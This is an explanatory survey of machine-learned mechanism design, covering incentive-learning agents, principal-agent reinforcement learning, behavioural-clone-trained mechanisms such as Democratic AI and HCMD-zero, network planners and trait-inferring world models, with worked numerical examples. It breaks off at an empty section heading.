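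"Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents" uses a game called Escape Room to show why an agent that rewards others needs to account for how they learn. In the two-player version, one player can earn a reward of 10 by leaving through a door, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1. Both would be better off if the first player gave the second 2 for pulling the lever. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering this because it credits an action with the rewards that follow in the same game. The gift changes the second player's behaviour only in later games, after that player has learned from it, so in the game where it is given it looks like a pure loss.

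Yang and colleagues therefore have the agents play once and let the recipients update their strategies. The agents then play again, and each payer adjusts its incentives according to how it did in the second game. The adjustment uses the chain rule:

effect of the incentive on the payer's return = (effect of the incentive on the recipient's updated strategy) × (effect of that strategy on the payer's return).

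With several recipients, the payer adds up these products. It also subtracts what the incentives cost.

The employer and the worker show what one such step does. The slope of the worker's payoff is b − e, so with a step size of 0.1 his next effort is

e′ = e + 0.1 × (b − e).

Raising the bonus by one unit therefore raises his next effort by 0.1. If the bonus and his effort are both 0.2, the employer keeps 0.8 of each extra unit of effort, so his extra effort earns her 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 per unit of bonus. But she also pays the higher bonus on the effort he already makes, which costs her 0.2 per unit of bonus. By this calculation, she should cut the bonus, although 0.2 is already far below the best value of 0.5.

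It goes wrong because, after one learning step, the worker has made only a tenth of his eventual change in effort. If the employer holds the bonus fixed and follows him through n learning steps, the effect on his effort is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. The table shows where the bonus settles, once the worker has caught up, for each number of steps the employer looks ahead.

| Learning steps ahead | Effect of bonus on effort | Final bonus | Profit |
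|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Yang and colleagues list as an open problem that the cost of an incentive can drive the incentive to zero before its effect becomes measurable. They suggest differentiating through several learning steps while the incentive stays fixed.

One step was enough in the paper's experiments, which capped the rewards agents could give each other at a level that could outweigh what the recipient lost by cooperating. In Escape Room, agents came close to the best possible joint score with both two and three players. Ordinary learners that could give rewards as an action succeeded in only some runs. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, one agent took up cleaning while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

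Late in training, the apple-picker also began to reward a scripted agent that aimed at the waste and missed. Its real partner had stopped missing by then, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the incentive function no longer distinguished hits from misses. A learned incentive may be reliable only for behaviour that the agents still occasionally try. The method can also lead one agent to exploit another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that used it against an ordinary learner rewarded the other for cooperating and then defected.

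The calculation requires the agent giving the reward to know the recipient's strategy and learning rule. Yang and colleagues also built a version that estimates the strategy from observed actions, but it solved Escape Room more slowly and still assumed that the recipient learns by the same kind of gradient step.

### Contracts between AI agents

An AI agent that works for one company may depend on agents that belong to others, which it can pay but not retrain. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) train the paying agent, called the principal, to offer a new contract at every step of a task. Each contract sets a non-negative payment for each observable result.

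The algorithm works out the agent's best behaviour under the current contracts, then the best contracts given that behaviour, and repeats. For a task of T steps, it reaches an equilibrium within T + 1 rounds. It solves the last step first, since no later decisions affect it, and then each earlier step in turn. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect, which means the contracts are optimal from every point of the task onwards. This rules out threats that the principal would not want to carry out. A principal who could commit to such threats in advance might earn more.

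The proof assumes an exact solution on both levels, and small errors can greatly reduce what the principal keeps. In the earlier example with three levels of effort, a principal who mistakenly offered 2.99 instead of 3 would keep about 2.5 on average instead of 3.5. Ivanov and colleagues show that small extra payments, which they call nudging, can guard against this. In randomly generated problems with a single agent, learned contracts came within 1–2% of the best possible result even without nudging, although the principal targeted the optimal action in only about 90% of situations.

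A harder test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid. A coin is worth 1 to a player of the same colour and 0.2 to the other player, so the pair does best if each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish learners take both colours. The principal learned contracts that made its recommended move best for each player whatever the other did. These contracts raised total welfare to the level that fully cooperative players reach, with payments of just over 30% of that welfare. Paying out the same budget as a constant share of welfare was much less effective.

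Ivanov and colleagues then froze the principal's policy and trained new players from scratch against it. Welfare and payments stayed close to their earlier levels, and the players followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of situations, so the contracts did not depend on the particular players used in training. But the new players used the same family of learning algorithm as the old ones, so this was a weaker test than one with another company's agents.

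### Several followers, or one with unknown rewards

Wei and colleagues (2026) consider a leader who pays several followers, each of whom works on a separate problem without affecting the others. The textbook way to differentiate through the followers' best responses inverts a large matrix of second derivatives at every update. Wei and colleagues avoid this by searching for the payments and the followers' strategies together, while requiring that the strategies earn the followers as much as their best responses would. They prove that the search converges if rewards and payments stay within fixed bounds, the cost of the payments varies smoothly, and the steps are small enough. The leader must also know each follower's rewards and surroundings.

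The proof guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes in the payments no longer help. In one example, the first follower does what the leader wants for a payment of 1, and the second does so for 2. The leader gains 5 if one of them complies and 6 if both do. After payments, the leader nets 4 by paying only the first follower, 3 by paying only the second, and 3 by paying both. Paying nobody nets 0, but this is also a stationary point, because a payment of 0.1 costs money without changing either follower's behaviour. In a test with two simulated robots, the leader's final score was 0.07, 1.75 or 8.94, depending on the strategies the search started from.

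A leader often does not know what a follower wants. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) infers the follower's rewards from its observed behaviour. But different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a driver's left turn leads into a certain district, and the inferred reward differs from the true one only by adding 5 points for the turn and subtracting 5 when the driver leaves the district. Both rewards predict the same driving. If the leader then reroutes the road so that the turn leads elsewhere, the inferred reward still adds 5 points for the turn but no longer subtracts them, so the model predicts too many left turns.

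The leader's own changes to the follower's surroundings help to resolve this, because each change produces a new response, and a wrong reward that fitted the earlier responses will usually fail to fit the new one. Kusaka and colleagues prove that the combined observations identify the reward up to a constant, which does not affect the leader's calculation. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the surroundings vary enough, and that the follower responds optimally each time, apart from a standard amount of randomness. Their basic guarantee for limited data also assumes that estimates from different rounds are independent, which is not strictly true when each round's rules depend on the last. The leader still needs a model or simulator of the surroundings. These results concern the accuracy of the inferred reward and the gradient, so they do not show that the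 leader ends up with the best rules.

One of their experiments shows how a leader loses points by ignoring the follower's adaptation. The leader earns a point whenever the follower enters a certain state. The follower wants to move on from there, but the leader can send it back, which penalises the follower and earns the leader another point when the follower returns. A leader that ignored the follower's learning always sent it back, and the follower learned to avoid the state altogether. A leader trained with the full method learned to let the follower pass.

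### When to use reward-maximising agents

This approach fits best when the participants are programs that maximise a known reward. Even then, the builder should check that they behave this way, since Malenfant found that Claude Fable 5 nearly always paid for safety checks that lowered its own payoff. Zheng and colleagues consider rationality a good assumption for people when the stakes are high and the situation repeats, and they think both conditions hold for income tax. The approach is also useful for finding loopholes and for rules so new that nobody has data about them.

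Training can fail visibly, with rewards that rise and fall without settling. Suppose an inspector audits less because taxpayers are honest. Cheating then becomes profitable, so taxpayers start to cheat, the inspector audits more, and taxpayers become honest again. Two learners that each respond to the other's latest behaviour can repeat this cycle indefinitely, so the final policy depends on when training happens to stop.

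Other failures leave a smooth training curve. The search may stop at a poor stationary point, as it did in Wei and colleagues' robot test. Repeating the search from different starting points will often reveal this. Zheng and colleagues' tax schedules were fairly consistent across repeated runs. The median distance between schedules was 0.15 for runs of the same economy, compared with 0.57 for runs of different economies.

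But those repeated runs all used the same learning algorithm, and the choice of algorithm can change the result. The employer in the table ends up offering 0.09 or 0.39 depending only on how many of the worker's learning steps she follows. Learning algorithms also differ in which equilibrium they tend to find. Ivanov and colleagues note that reinforcement learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma typically miss the equilibrium in which each player cooperates as long as the other does. A principal trained on such learners might pay for cooperation that other agents would have kept up without payment. A builder can check for this by freezing the mechanism and training new agents on it with a different algorithm, or can train the mechanism from the start to perform well even in the worst equilibrium.

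Agents that share a wrong payoff function will pass all of these checks, because every algorithm then maximises that same function. Only tests with real participants can expose the error. Koster and colleagues tested with human groups a mechanism that had been trained on rational players.

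## Training against imitations of human players

To simulate people with agents that maximise reward, the builder has to guess people's payoff function. Behavioural cloning avoids this by training a neural network on recordings of people playing. The network learns to predict each person's next move from what that person could see at the time. Once trained, it is called a behavioural clone and can take a player's place in any number of simulated games. The clone imitates people rather than maximising a payoff. If people stop contributing when a rule seems unfair, the clone will do the same, provided the recordings contain enough examples of this.

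Koster and colleagues designed their public goods mechanism this way and call the procedure Democratic AI. They recorded people playing under various division rules, trained clones on the recordings, trained a mechanism on the clones, and tested it on new people. They then added the new games to the recordings and repeated the cycle.

### Building the clones and the mechanism

Each clone is a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one round to the next. After every round it receives 16 numbers: the four players' endowments, contributions, contributions as a fraction of endowment, and payouts. It then gives a probability for each contribution the player might make next, from 0 to 10 coins. Training raises the probability of what the recorded person did by reducing a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 1.61 if the clone gave the person's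 real choice a 20% chance and 0.69 if it gave it 50%. The recordings came from about 4,000 pilot participants. The researchers chose the network's size and settings by how well it predicted another 384 people.

The clones also had to vote, because the mechanism's objective was to win votes. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was the payout relative to the endowment. Koster and colleagues therefore added up each player's relative payouts over ten rounds under both mechanisms, took the difference, d, and set the probability of voting for the first mechanism at

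1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d)).

A player with an endowment of 2 coins who receives 0.2 coins more per round under the first mechanism has a d of 1 and an 80% probability of voting for it. A player with an endowment of 10 coins would have to receive 1 coin more per round to be equally likely to vote for it.

The mechanism is another network, which reads the endowments and contributions of the current round and divides the fund into four shares. At every training step, the clones played 512 games under this network and 512 under a rival rule, and then cast 2,048 votes. The software estimated which small changes to the network would win more votes and made them. After 10,000 steps, or about ten million simulated games, the researchers froze the network.

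The clones had also helped to choose the rival. Koster and colleagues made a family of handwritten rules compete for the clones' votes, and the winner was a rule they call liberal egalitarian, which pays players according to the fraction of their endowment that they contribute. If one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and all contribute half, the fund of 8 coins grows to 12.8. Each player then receives 3.2 coins, although the rich player put in 5 and the others put in 1 each.

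### The votes of new players

In the main test, 2,508 new people played in groups of four. One player in each group had 10 coins per round and the other three had between 2 and 10. Each group played a practice block with equal sharing, then ten rounds under the learned mechanism and ten under a rival, in varying order. The players then voted on which of the two to use for a final block. A mechanism's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. Smaller experiments compared the learned mechanism with two other rivals in the same way.

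| Rival | Voters | Share voting for the clone-trained mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 776 | 66.2% |
| Payout proportional to coins contributed | 740 | 60.8% |
| Payout by fraction of endowment contributed | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Mechanism trained on rational players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The learned mechanism beat the first two rivals at every level of inequality. It beat the liberal egalitarian rule more narrowly overall. It received 64.5% of the vote when all players had the same endowment, but only 47.4% in the most unequal groups, which is statistically a tie.

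The two rules are similar, since the learned mechanism also rewards players for the fraction of their endowment they contribute. The main difference is that it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. Koster and colleagues conclude that people in this kind of dilemma like a rule that penalises free riders.

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour on simulated players and earned £2 for each vote they won. Unlike the network, they could remember earlier rounds. But they responded less than the network did to what players contributed, and paid too little to poorer players who gave generously. The comparison covered only groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, and the network had received far more training than the referees.

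### Clones compared with rational players

The fourth row of the table is the most informative for choosing an agent model. Koster and colleagues trained a second mechanism in the same way, except that its simulated players maximised their own returns instead of imitating people. This mechanism paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who hold three of the four votes. When real people played under it, the rich player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less.

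The poorer players depend heavily on the rich player's coins. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, full contributions grow to 25.6 coins, and the liberal egalitarian rule pays each player 6.4. If the rich player contributes nothing, the other three share 9.6 coins and get 3.2 each. But the rich player ends with 10 coins by contributing nothing and 6.4 by contributing everything, so a perfectly selfish one would contribute nothing even under this fairly moderate rule. A mechanism trained on such players may have been penalized little for neglecting them, whereas real rich players were willing to contribute under a rule that treated them better.

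When everyone had the same endowment, the two mechanisms performed almost identically, and the clone-trained one received 47.9% of the votes. Self-interest described people well enough in that case, and the human recordings added nothing. The result supports training on clones when participants have unequal endowments, but it comes from one game and one mechanism of each kind. *The Good Shepherd*'s network also did well with human groups, without any human recordings, but it was not compared with a clone-trained mechanism.

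### A common pool that players can exhaust

In the public goods game, players receive new coins every round. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) applied the same procedure to a shared resource that, like a fishery, can run out. The experiments and the collection of training data involved 4,952 people.

The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the mechanism offers some or all of it to four players, who each decide how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40% and goes back into the pool. The game lasts up to 40 rounds, although the players don't know this, and ends early if the pool is empty.

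Suppose the mechanism always divides the whole pool equally, so each player first receives 50 units. If everyone keeps 29% and returns the rest, the pool refills to 200 and the group earns about 57 units per round, or nearly 2,300 over the game. If everyone keeps half, the pool shrinks by 30% per round and the group earns about 333 units in total. But if one player keeps all 50 units while the others return 71%, that player earns 50 that round instead of 14, and the pool still refills to 150.

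Handwritten rules did poorly with human groups. When all players received equal offers, only 5% of games reached the last round with all four players still active. A proportional rule, which offers each player the same share of the pool as their share of the previous round's returns, kept the pool going in 60% of games, but never with all four players active. That rule creates a poverty trap, because a player who returns nothing in one round receives no further offers and so has nothing to return. An even mixture of the two rules kept all four players active to the end in 30% of games.

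The researchers trained clones on 537 recorded games, in which people played under random offers, mixtures of the equal and proportional rules, and an early prototype of the learned mechanism. From many saved versions of the clones, they picked four that earned a lot under the handwritten rules and little under random offers. The chosen clones therefore reflected both the recordings and the researchers' view of how clones ought to behave.

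The mechanism's objective was to maximize the players' total earnings, and unlike the one in Democratic AI, it had a memory. In the first experiment, 640 new people played in groups of four, with 40 groups under the learned mechanism and 40 under each of three handwritten rules. Players earned about 150% more under the learned mechanism than under the proportional rule, the best of the handwritten ones. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. The coefficient is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. The pool lasted to the final round in 65% of games, and in 55% of those all four players were still active.

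When the pool was low, the mechanism gave most of it to players who had returned a lot. As the pool filled, it made more equal offers. When players kept everything, it usually excluded them for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer.

Koster and colleagues found that games simulated with the clones closely matched human games under all four mechanisms in total earnings, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. The match for the learned mechanism is the most impressive because the recordings included only a prototype of it.

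### A simple rule taken from the learned policy

A network with a memory is hard to explain to the people it governs, so Koster and colleagues wrote a short formula that imitates its main habit. Let R be the size of the pool and s the weight on equal offers. Then

offer to a player = s × R/4 + (1 − s) × R × (the player's share of the last round's returns),

where s = (R/200)^k.

They tried many values of k on the clones and found that k = 22 produced the highest earnings. With such a high exponent, the rule is close to proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows the rule's offers when one player returned nothing in the last round and the other three returned equal amounts.

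| Pool | Weight on equal offers | Offer to the player who returned nothing | Offer to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 58.5 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 50.0 |

An excluded player therefore gets back in only once the others have refilled the pool. In simulation, rules that readmitted players sooner did worse, because they offered returning players too little to take a real part in the economy.

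In a second experiment, new groups earned about as much under the formula as under the learned mechanism, and more than under the proportional rule. The formula also produced less inequality than either. Simulations with the clones had predicted this result before anyone had played under the formula, which is stronger evidence of the clones' accuracy than their match with human play under the rules in their training data.

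The researchers then trained new clones on 990 games and used them to train a new mechanism. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per mechanism, groups earned more under the new mechanism than under the formula, but with more inequality. Players rated the formula as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

That preference is hard to interpret. Players under the formula had read a plain description of how it worked, while players under the learned mechanism had read only that it aimed to earn everyone as much money as possible. Each group also rated only the mechanism it had played under. The ratings may partly show that people like rules they can understand in advance, which would be a reason to use the formula.

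A fourth experiment tested whether the benefits would fade with experience. Groups played three games in a row, either under the learned mechanism or under the proportional rule with an explanation that keeping 29% would sustain the pool. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the learned mechanism and fell under the proportional rule. So players did not learn to exploit the mechanism, at least within three games.

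### Changing who plays with whom

A mechanism can also encourage cooperation without moving money. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, placed 16 players on a network. In each of 15 rounds, each player either cooperated, paying 0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.1, or defected, which cost nothing. A trained planner then recommended links to make or break, and the players could refuse.

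The simulated players were much simpler than neural clones. A formula gave each player's chance of cooperating, based on the number of neighbours, the number and proportion of them who cooperated, and a randomly drawn personal disposition. The researchers fitted the formula's parameters to people's behaviour under the simpler planners used for comparison.

Across all conditions, 69.5% of players cooperated in the first round. By the last round, cooperation had risen to 77.7% under the learned planner and fallen to 42.8% in networks that never changed. It ended at 57.0% when the recommendations were random, and at 61.2% under a rule from earlier research that separated defectors from cooperators.

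The learned planner treated defectors more gently than that rule did. Early in the game, it linked many of them to cooperators. It nearly always recommended breaking links between two defectors, and later it increasingly recommended breaking those between defectors and cooperators too. Defectors ended up in small neighbourhoods almost entirely of cooperators. On average they never earned less than cooperators, so earnings alone gave them no reason to change. McKee and colleagues suggest that conformity and a preference for fairness help explain why people cooperated anyway. A simple formula fitted to human choices was enough for the planner to find this strategy, which it would probably have missed with a model of purely selfish players.

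A simple rule could again replace the learned planner, and it did about as well in 14 new groups. The chance that the rule recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector rises from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. Two other planners produced networks with as many links or more but ignored whether players cooperated, and cooperation fell under both. The number of links alone therefore does not explain the learned planner's success.

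*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) combines the two problems by giving networked players overlapping pools. It also reduces the learned policy to simple rules. Where some players have many more links than others, the rules protect poorly connected players from poverty traps, reward contributions from moderately connected players, and stop the best connected from accumulating too much. The rules come from simulation, so they are proposals to test in a human trial.

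### Clones of people who played under other rules

The Lucas critique applies to clones because they learn from people who played under earlier mechanisms. Tacchetti and colleagues see this as a general paradox, because finding a good mechanism requires a good model of people, and training that model requires data from the mechanism. Suppose every recorded rule paid something to a player who contributed four coins out of ten. A clone will still predict how people would respond to a rule that paid such a player nothing, but the recordings contain no evidence for that prediction.

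Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, address the problem by changing the mechanism a little at a time and collecting new data after every change. They used the same public goods game and began with a random mechanism. Each cycle has four steps:

1. New groups play two games under the current mechanism and vote for the one they preferred.
2. Clones learn to contribute and vote from all the recordings so far.
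3. The mechanism trains on these clones by competing for their votes against copies of itself.
4. The process stops if the newest mechanism no longer wins more simulated votes than earlier ones.

People can usefully vote between two games with identical rules because the games turn out differently when players make different choices. If a group votes for the game in which generous players happened to do well, the clones learn that people like that outcome, and the mechanism learns to produce it more often, without anyone having to write a good rival rule in advance.

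In every cycle except the last, Balaguer and colleagues stopped training the mechanism after 2,000 updates. A longer run might have moved it too far from the recorded rules for the clones to predict players' behavior accurately. Shorter runs make the predictions more reliable but require more cycles, and so more people. The process took seven cycles and 1,656 participants, and cost about $40,000 in total.

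The clones went out of date. On games from the fourth cycle, the third cycle's clones had a prediction error 13.8% higher than clones whose training included fourth-cycle data. The second cycle's clones had an error 23.3% higher. Balaguer and colleagues attribute this to people behaving differently as the mechanism changed. Some of the gap may also exist because the earlier clones had fewer games to learn from.

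The final mechanism won 54.3% of new players' votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06). The mechanism in Democratic AI won 54.5%, but developing it took almost four times as many recorded games, 4,809 instead of 1,242. The two mechanisms are similar, and both pay very little to players who contribute a small fraction of their endowment. In one condition, a rich player who gave nothing still received 17% of the fund under the mechanism from the fourth cycle, but only 6.1% under the one from the seventh.

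Repeated data collection can harm people outside the laboratory, because they have to live under unfinished mechanisms. A bad benefits system could leave a family without money for rent, a much greater loss than the few pounds at stake in an online game. Balaguer and colleagues accept that their method suits only situations where such experiments are safe, and suggest ruling out harmful policies beforehand or starting with simulated data. Tacchetti and colleagues propose starting from a rule that is optimal for rational agents, which might also reduce the number of cycles. Participants who know that their choices will train the next version may also try to influence it.

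### Missing a jump between equilibria

Small steps work best when behaviour changes gradually, but sometimes a whole group moves from one equilibrium to another at once. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, whose adoption jumps once enough people own one.

Suppose a town has 100 households, and 10 of them will buy a telephone at any price. To each of the others, a telephone is worth one coin for every household it can call. At 30 coins, or any other price above 10, only the first 10 households buy, because a telephone that reaches 10 households is worth only 10 coins to the rest. At 9 coins, a telephone is worth more than it costs, so the other 90 households buy one too. Each telephone then reaches 99 households, and people will still want one if the price returns to 30 coins.

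A clone trained on prices between 15 and 30 coins, where there were always exactly 10 owners, has no basis for predicting a different number at 9 coins. A principal that relied on it would therefore find no benefit in a temporary subsidy. Simulating agents that maximise a correctly specified payoff would reveal the jump in ownership. A clone that also takes the number of owners as an input might predict how a jump continues once it has started, but only if the recordings included towns with many telephones.

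*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that, even for a single decision-maker, transferring a cloned policy to a new environment can produce meaningless behaviour or actions that the new environment forbids. The alternative is to infer what the person wants and work out their best behaviour under the new rules. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that this method is also limited, because people rarely use strategies outside the current equilibrium, so their recorded choices give little evidence of how much they would like the results of those strategies.

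### From short online games to lasting institutions

Google DeepMind ran the human trials of Democratic AI, the common-pool mechanism, the network planner and HCMD-zero, recruiting people through crowdsourcing websites. Participants in the first two came only from Britain and the United States. A typical session lasted about half an hour. Players could not talk to each other, hire an adviser, campaign against the rules or leave for a better group, as people under a real tax or benefit system can. Clones cannot learn responses that the game does not allow. In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues described the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage, with no mechanism ready for public use.

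Testing a clone on new people also does not show that it works in a new situation. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses a simulator of how people revise their house-price estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers divided 437 participants into separate groups for training the simulator, checking it, training the mechanism and evaluating the result, so the simulator could not score well by memorising individuals. But the same houses could appear in every group, so the evaluation did not cover unfamiliar houses.

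Newer data allow a broader test of whether clones can predict human behaviour under rules they weren't trained on. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses recordings of 366 public goods games, each with a different design. The games vary in how much cooperation pays and in whether players can communicate, reward or punish each other. A builder could train clones on some of these designs and test them on the rest.

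People may also behave differently when they know that AI is involved. *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) had 1,395 participants compete in two-bidder auctions for a prize of 100 points. Their opponent was another person, a behavioural clone of human bidders, or a program trained to play well against people. The researchers varied what participants knew about their opponent separately from who the opponent was, and found that the description affected how people competed. Recordings of people who believe they are playing other people may therefore poorly predict how they treat a clone, or a mechanism they know to be a machine.

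AI can affect how people play even when they neither use it nor face it directly. *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Kube, 2026) studied people who could not use AI but knew that others in their group might. They contributed less in a public goods game and made less effort in a game where the group's result depends on its weakest member. They also expected others to contribute less. The share of people who cooperate when others do stayed about the same. Clones trained on older recordings might therefore still predict how players respond to each other but overestimate how much they contribute at the start.

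## Inferring the hidden traits of heterogeneous agents

Behavioural clones learn from recordings of many people. Koster and colleagues' clones had a memory, so they could adjust their predictions to what each player had already done. A clone without a memory can only predict the average response of everyone who looks the same at that moment. That average may be right for the group but still mislead a principal who deals with each member individually.

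Suppose half the workers in a market are type A and accept a certain bonus with probability 0.9, while the other half are type B and accept it with probability 0.3. Overall, 60% accept. Preparing an offer costs the principal 5, and each acceptance earns her 10 after she pays the bonus, so she gains an average of 1 per offer. But she gains an average of 4 per offer to type A workers and loses an average of 2 per offer to type B workers. A principal who treats all workers as average makes offers to everyone and earns half as much as she would by making offers only to type A workers.

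The average model also underestimates how many workers would accept two offers in a row. It predicts 36%, but in this population 45% would, because workers who accept the first offer are more likely than average to accept the second.

### How responses reveal traits

The principal cannot see a worker's type, but she can infer it from responses with Bayes' rule. Starting from even odds, one acceptance raises the probability of type A to

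(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

A second acceptance raises it to 0.9, whereas refusing the first offer would have lowered it to 0.125. After one acceptance, a worker accepts again with probability 0.75, so another offer earns 2.5 on average. After a refusal, the probability is 0.375 and another offer would lose 1.25 on average, so the principal should stop making offers to that worker. Following this rule earns her an average of 2.5 per worker over two rounds, compared with 2 if she ignores the responses.

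The principal can learn about workers' types from their responses only when the types respond differently. If she doubled the bonus and 95% of each type accepted it, she would learn nothing about any worker's type. She may therefore have to use a less profitable mechanism for a while to learn the workers' types. The calculation also assumes that she knows each type's acceptance rate, that these rates stay the same, and that workers do not choose their responses to influence her estimate.

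### Two trackers and a world model

*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* presents SWM-AP, a method for a principal who starts without knowing how the types behave. It learns a world model, a simulator that predicts the result of each action the principal takes. The model takes the principal's current observation, the mechanism in force and an estimate of every agent's trait, and predicts the next observation and the immediate social welfare.

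Two further neural networks estimate the traits. A whole-episode tracker, which the paper calls the posterior trait tracker, reads the complete record of an episode after it has ended. This record contains the observations, the mechanisms and the welfare at each step. During play the rest of the episode hasn't happened yet, so a live tracker (the "prior trait tracker") has to work from the steps so far. Training repeats five steps:

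1. The principal plays episodes with its current policy, using the live tracker's estimates.
2. The whole-episode tracker and the world model train together on the recorded play.
3. The live tracker learns to predict the whole-episode tracker's estimate from the early part of each record.
4. The world model generates imagined episodes under the current policy.
5. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on the real and imagined episodes.

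The bonus example shows why it makes sense to train the live tracker on the whole-episode tracker's output. Suppose a worker has accepted the first of two offers. The whole-episode tracker will put the probability of type A at 0.9 if the worker also accepts the second offer, and at 0.3 if not. The worker accepts the second offer with probability 0.75, so the live tracker's best prediction is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives.

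One mismatch remains because the world model learns from traits estimated with hindsight, but in imagined play it receives the live tracker's estimates, which are less reliable early in an episode.

### The loss and the lower bound

The whole-episode tracker never sees a true trait. It trains with the world model on a single loss:

sum over all steps of (predicted next observation − actual next observation)² + c × KL.

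KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tracker's probabilities are from treating all traits as equally likely. With two traits, it is 0 for a fifty-fifty estimate and 0.69 for certainty. Giving one trait a higher probability than the others therefore helps only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the KL penalty, which is weighted by c.

The justification is a standard result about hidden variables. Let τ be the record of an episode, m the agents' traits, p(m) the probabilities of the traits before any play and q(m) the tracker's probabilities after reading the record. Then

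ln p(τ) ≥ average of ln p(τ | m) under q − KL(q, p(m)).

The left side is the log probability that the model assigns to what actually happened, and is hard to compute directly when there are many possible combinations of traits. Training raises the right side instead. For a worker who accepts two offers, both sides are easy to work out:

| Tracker's probability of type A | Average log probability of the record | KL penalty | Lower bound |
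|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.31 | 0 | −1.31 |
| 0.9 | −0.43 | 0.37 | −0.80 |
| 1 | −0.21 | 0.69 | −0.90 |

The true log probability is ln 0.45, or −0.80. The bound equals this value only when the tracker outputs the Bayesian posterior of 0.9, and it is lower when the tracker's probability is too low or too high.

The paper derives the loss from the bound by assuming that all traits are equally likely beforehand and that prediction errors follow a normal distribution. The log probability of an observation is then a constant minus its squared error divided by 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the errors. Maximising the bound is therefore equivalent to minimising the loss with c = 2σ². The full expression also includes the principal's own choices, but these drop out because the same policy produces the real and the imagined episodes.

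### Facilities, teams and taxes

The researchers tested SWM-AP in three simulated settings, with three runs per method. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, served as a baseline that learns only from play in the original simulator. MBPO and Dreamer also train on play generated by a world model, but do not infer a separate trait for each agent.

In the facility location game, the principal places five facilities on an eight-by-eight grid. Eight agents have fixed homes and hidden preferences, and follow fixed rules. The reward is the total number of visits. SWM-AP reached PPO's final reward in the fewest steps and ended with the highest reward of the four methods. The appendix gives exact figures for a version with 32 agents on a seven-by-seven grid. Each of those agents has one of two traits, which determines how it responds to distance and crowding.

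| Method | Final reward (± standard deviation) | Steps to reach MBPO's final reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.55 ± 0.03 | 353,600 |
| MBPO | 6.43 ± 0.04 | 433,600 |
| Dreamer | 6.57 ± 0.06 | 300,800 |
| SWM-AP | 6.62 ± 0.06 | 274,667 |

SWM-AP needed 22% fewer steps than PPO and 9% fewer than Dreamer. Its final reward was only about 1% higher than either's, and with three runs each, its lead of 0.05 over Dreamer could easily be chance. MBPO needed more steps than PPO and earned a lower reward, so a world model is not an advantage in itself. Even with SWM-AP's saving, 274,667 steps at five decisions per episode are about 55,000 episodes, far more than any city could run with real residents.

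In the second setting, four agents gather resources on a grid, and the principal divides them into teams. Each agent can produce one kind of resource but store only another kind, and it earns from storing only if a teammate can produce what it stores. Each member of a team of x agents has 0.05 × (x − 1) deducted from its earnings per step. The principal does not know who can produce what, and every ten steps it chooses among 14 ways of dividing the agents. SWM-AP again learned fastest and earned the group the most. In one example, its world model correctly predicted that an agent would move towards a resource, while MBPO's predicted that it would stay where it was.

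The taxation test used the AI Economist's simulated economy, where the hidden trait is building skill. SWM-AP kept productivity at about PPO's level and achieved more equality. MBPO also raised equality, but productivity fell so much that it had the lowest score on equality times productivity. Its poor result may be partly due to its policy network, which lacked the memory layer that PPO's and SWM-AP's had. The comparison also left out the Saez formula, the main rival in Zheng and colleagues' own tests, so it ranks the learning methods without establishing how good their taxes are.

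Imagined episodes in this economy lasted 1,000 steps, compared with five in the facility game. If each imagined step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error, 63% of these episodes would contain at least one. SWM-AP's good result suggests that its predictions were still accurate enough for the policy to learn from. The researchers did not run SWM-AP without its trackers, so it is uncertain how much of the advantage came from the traits.

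### When the estimated traits are wrong

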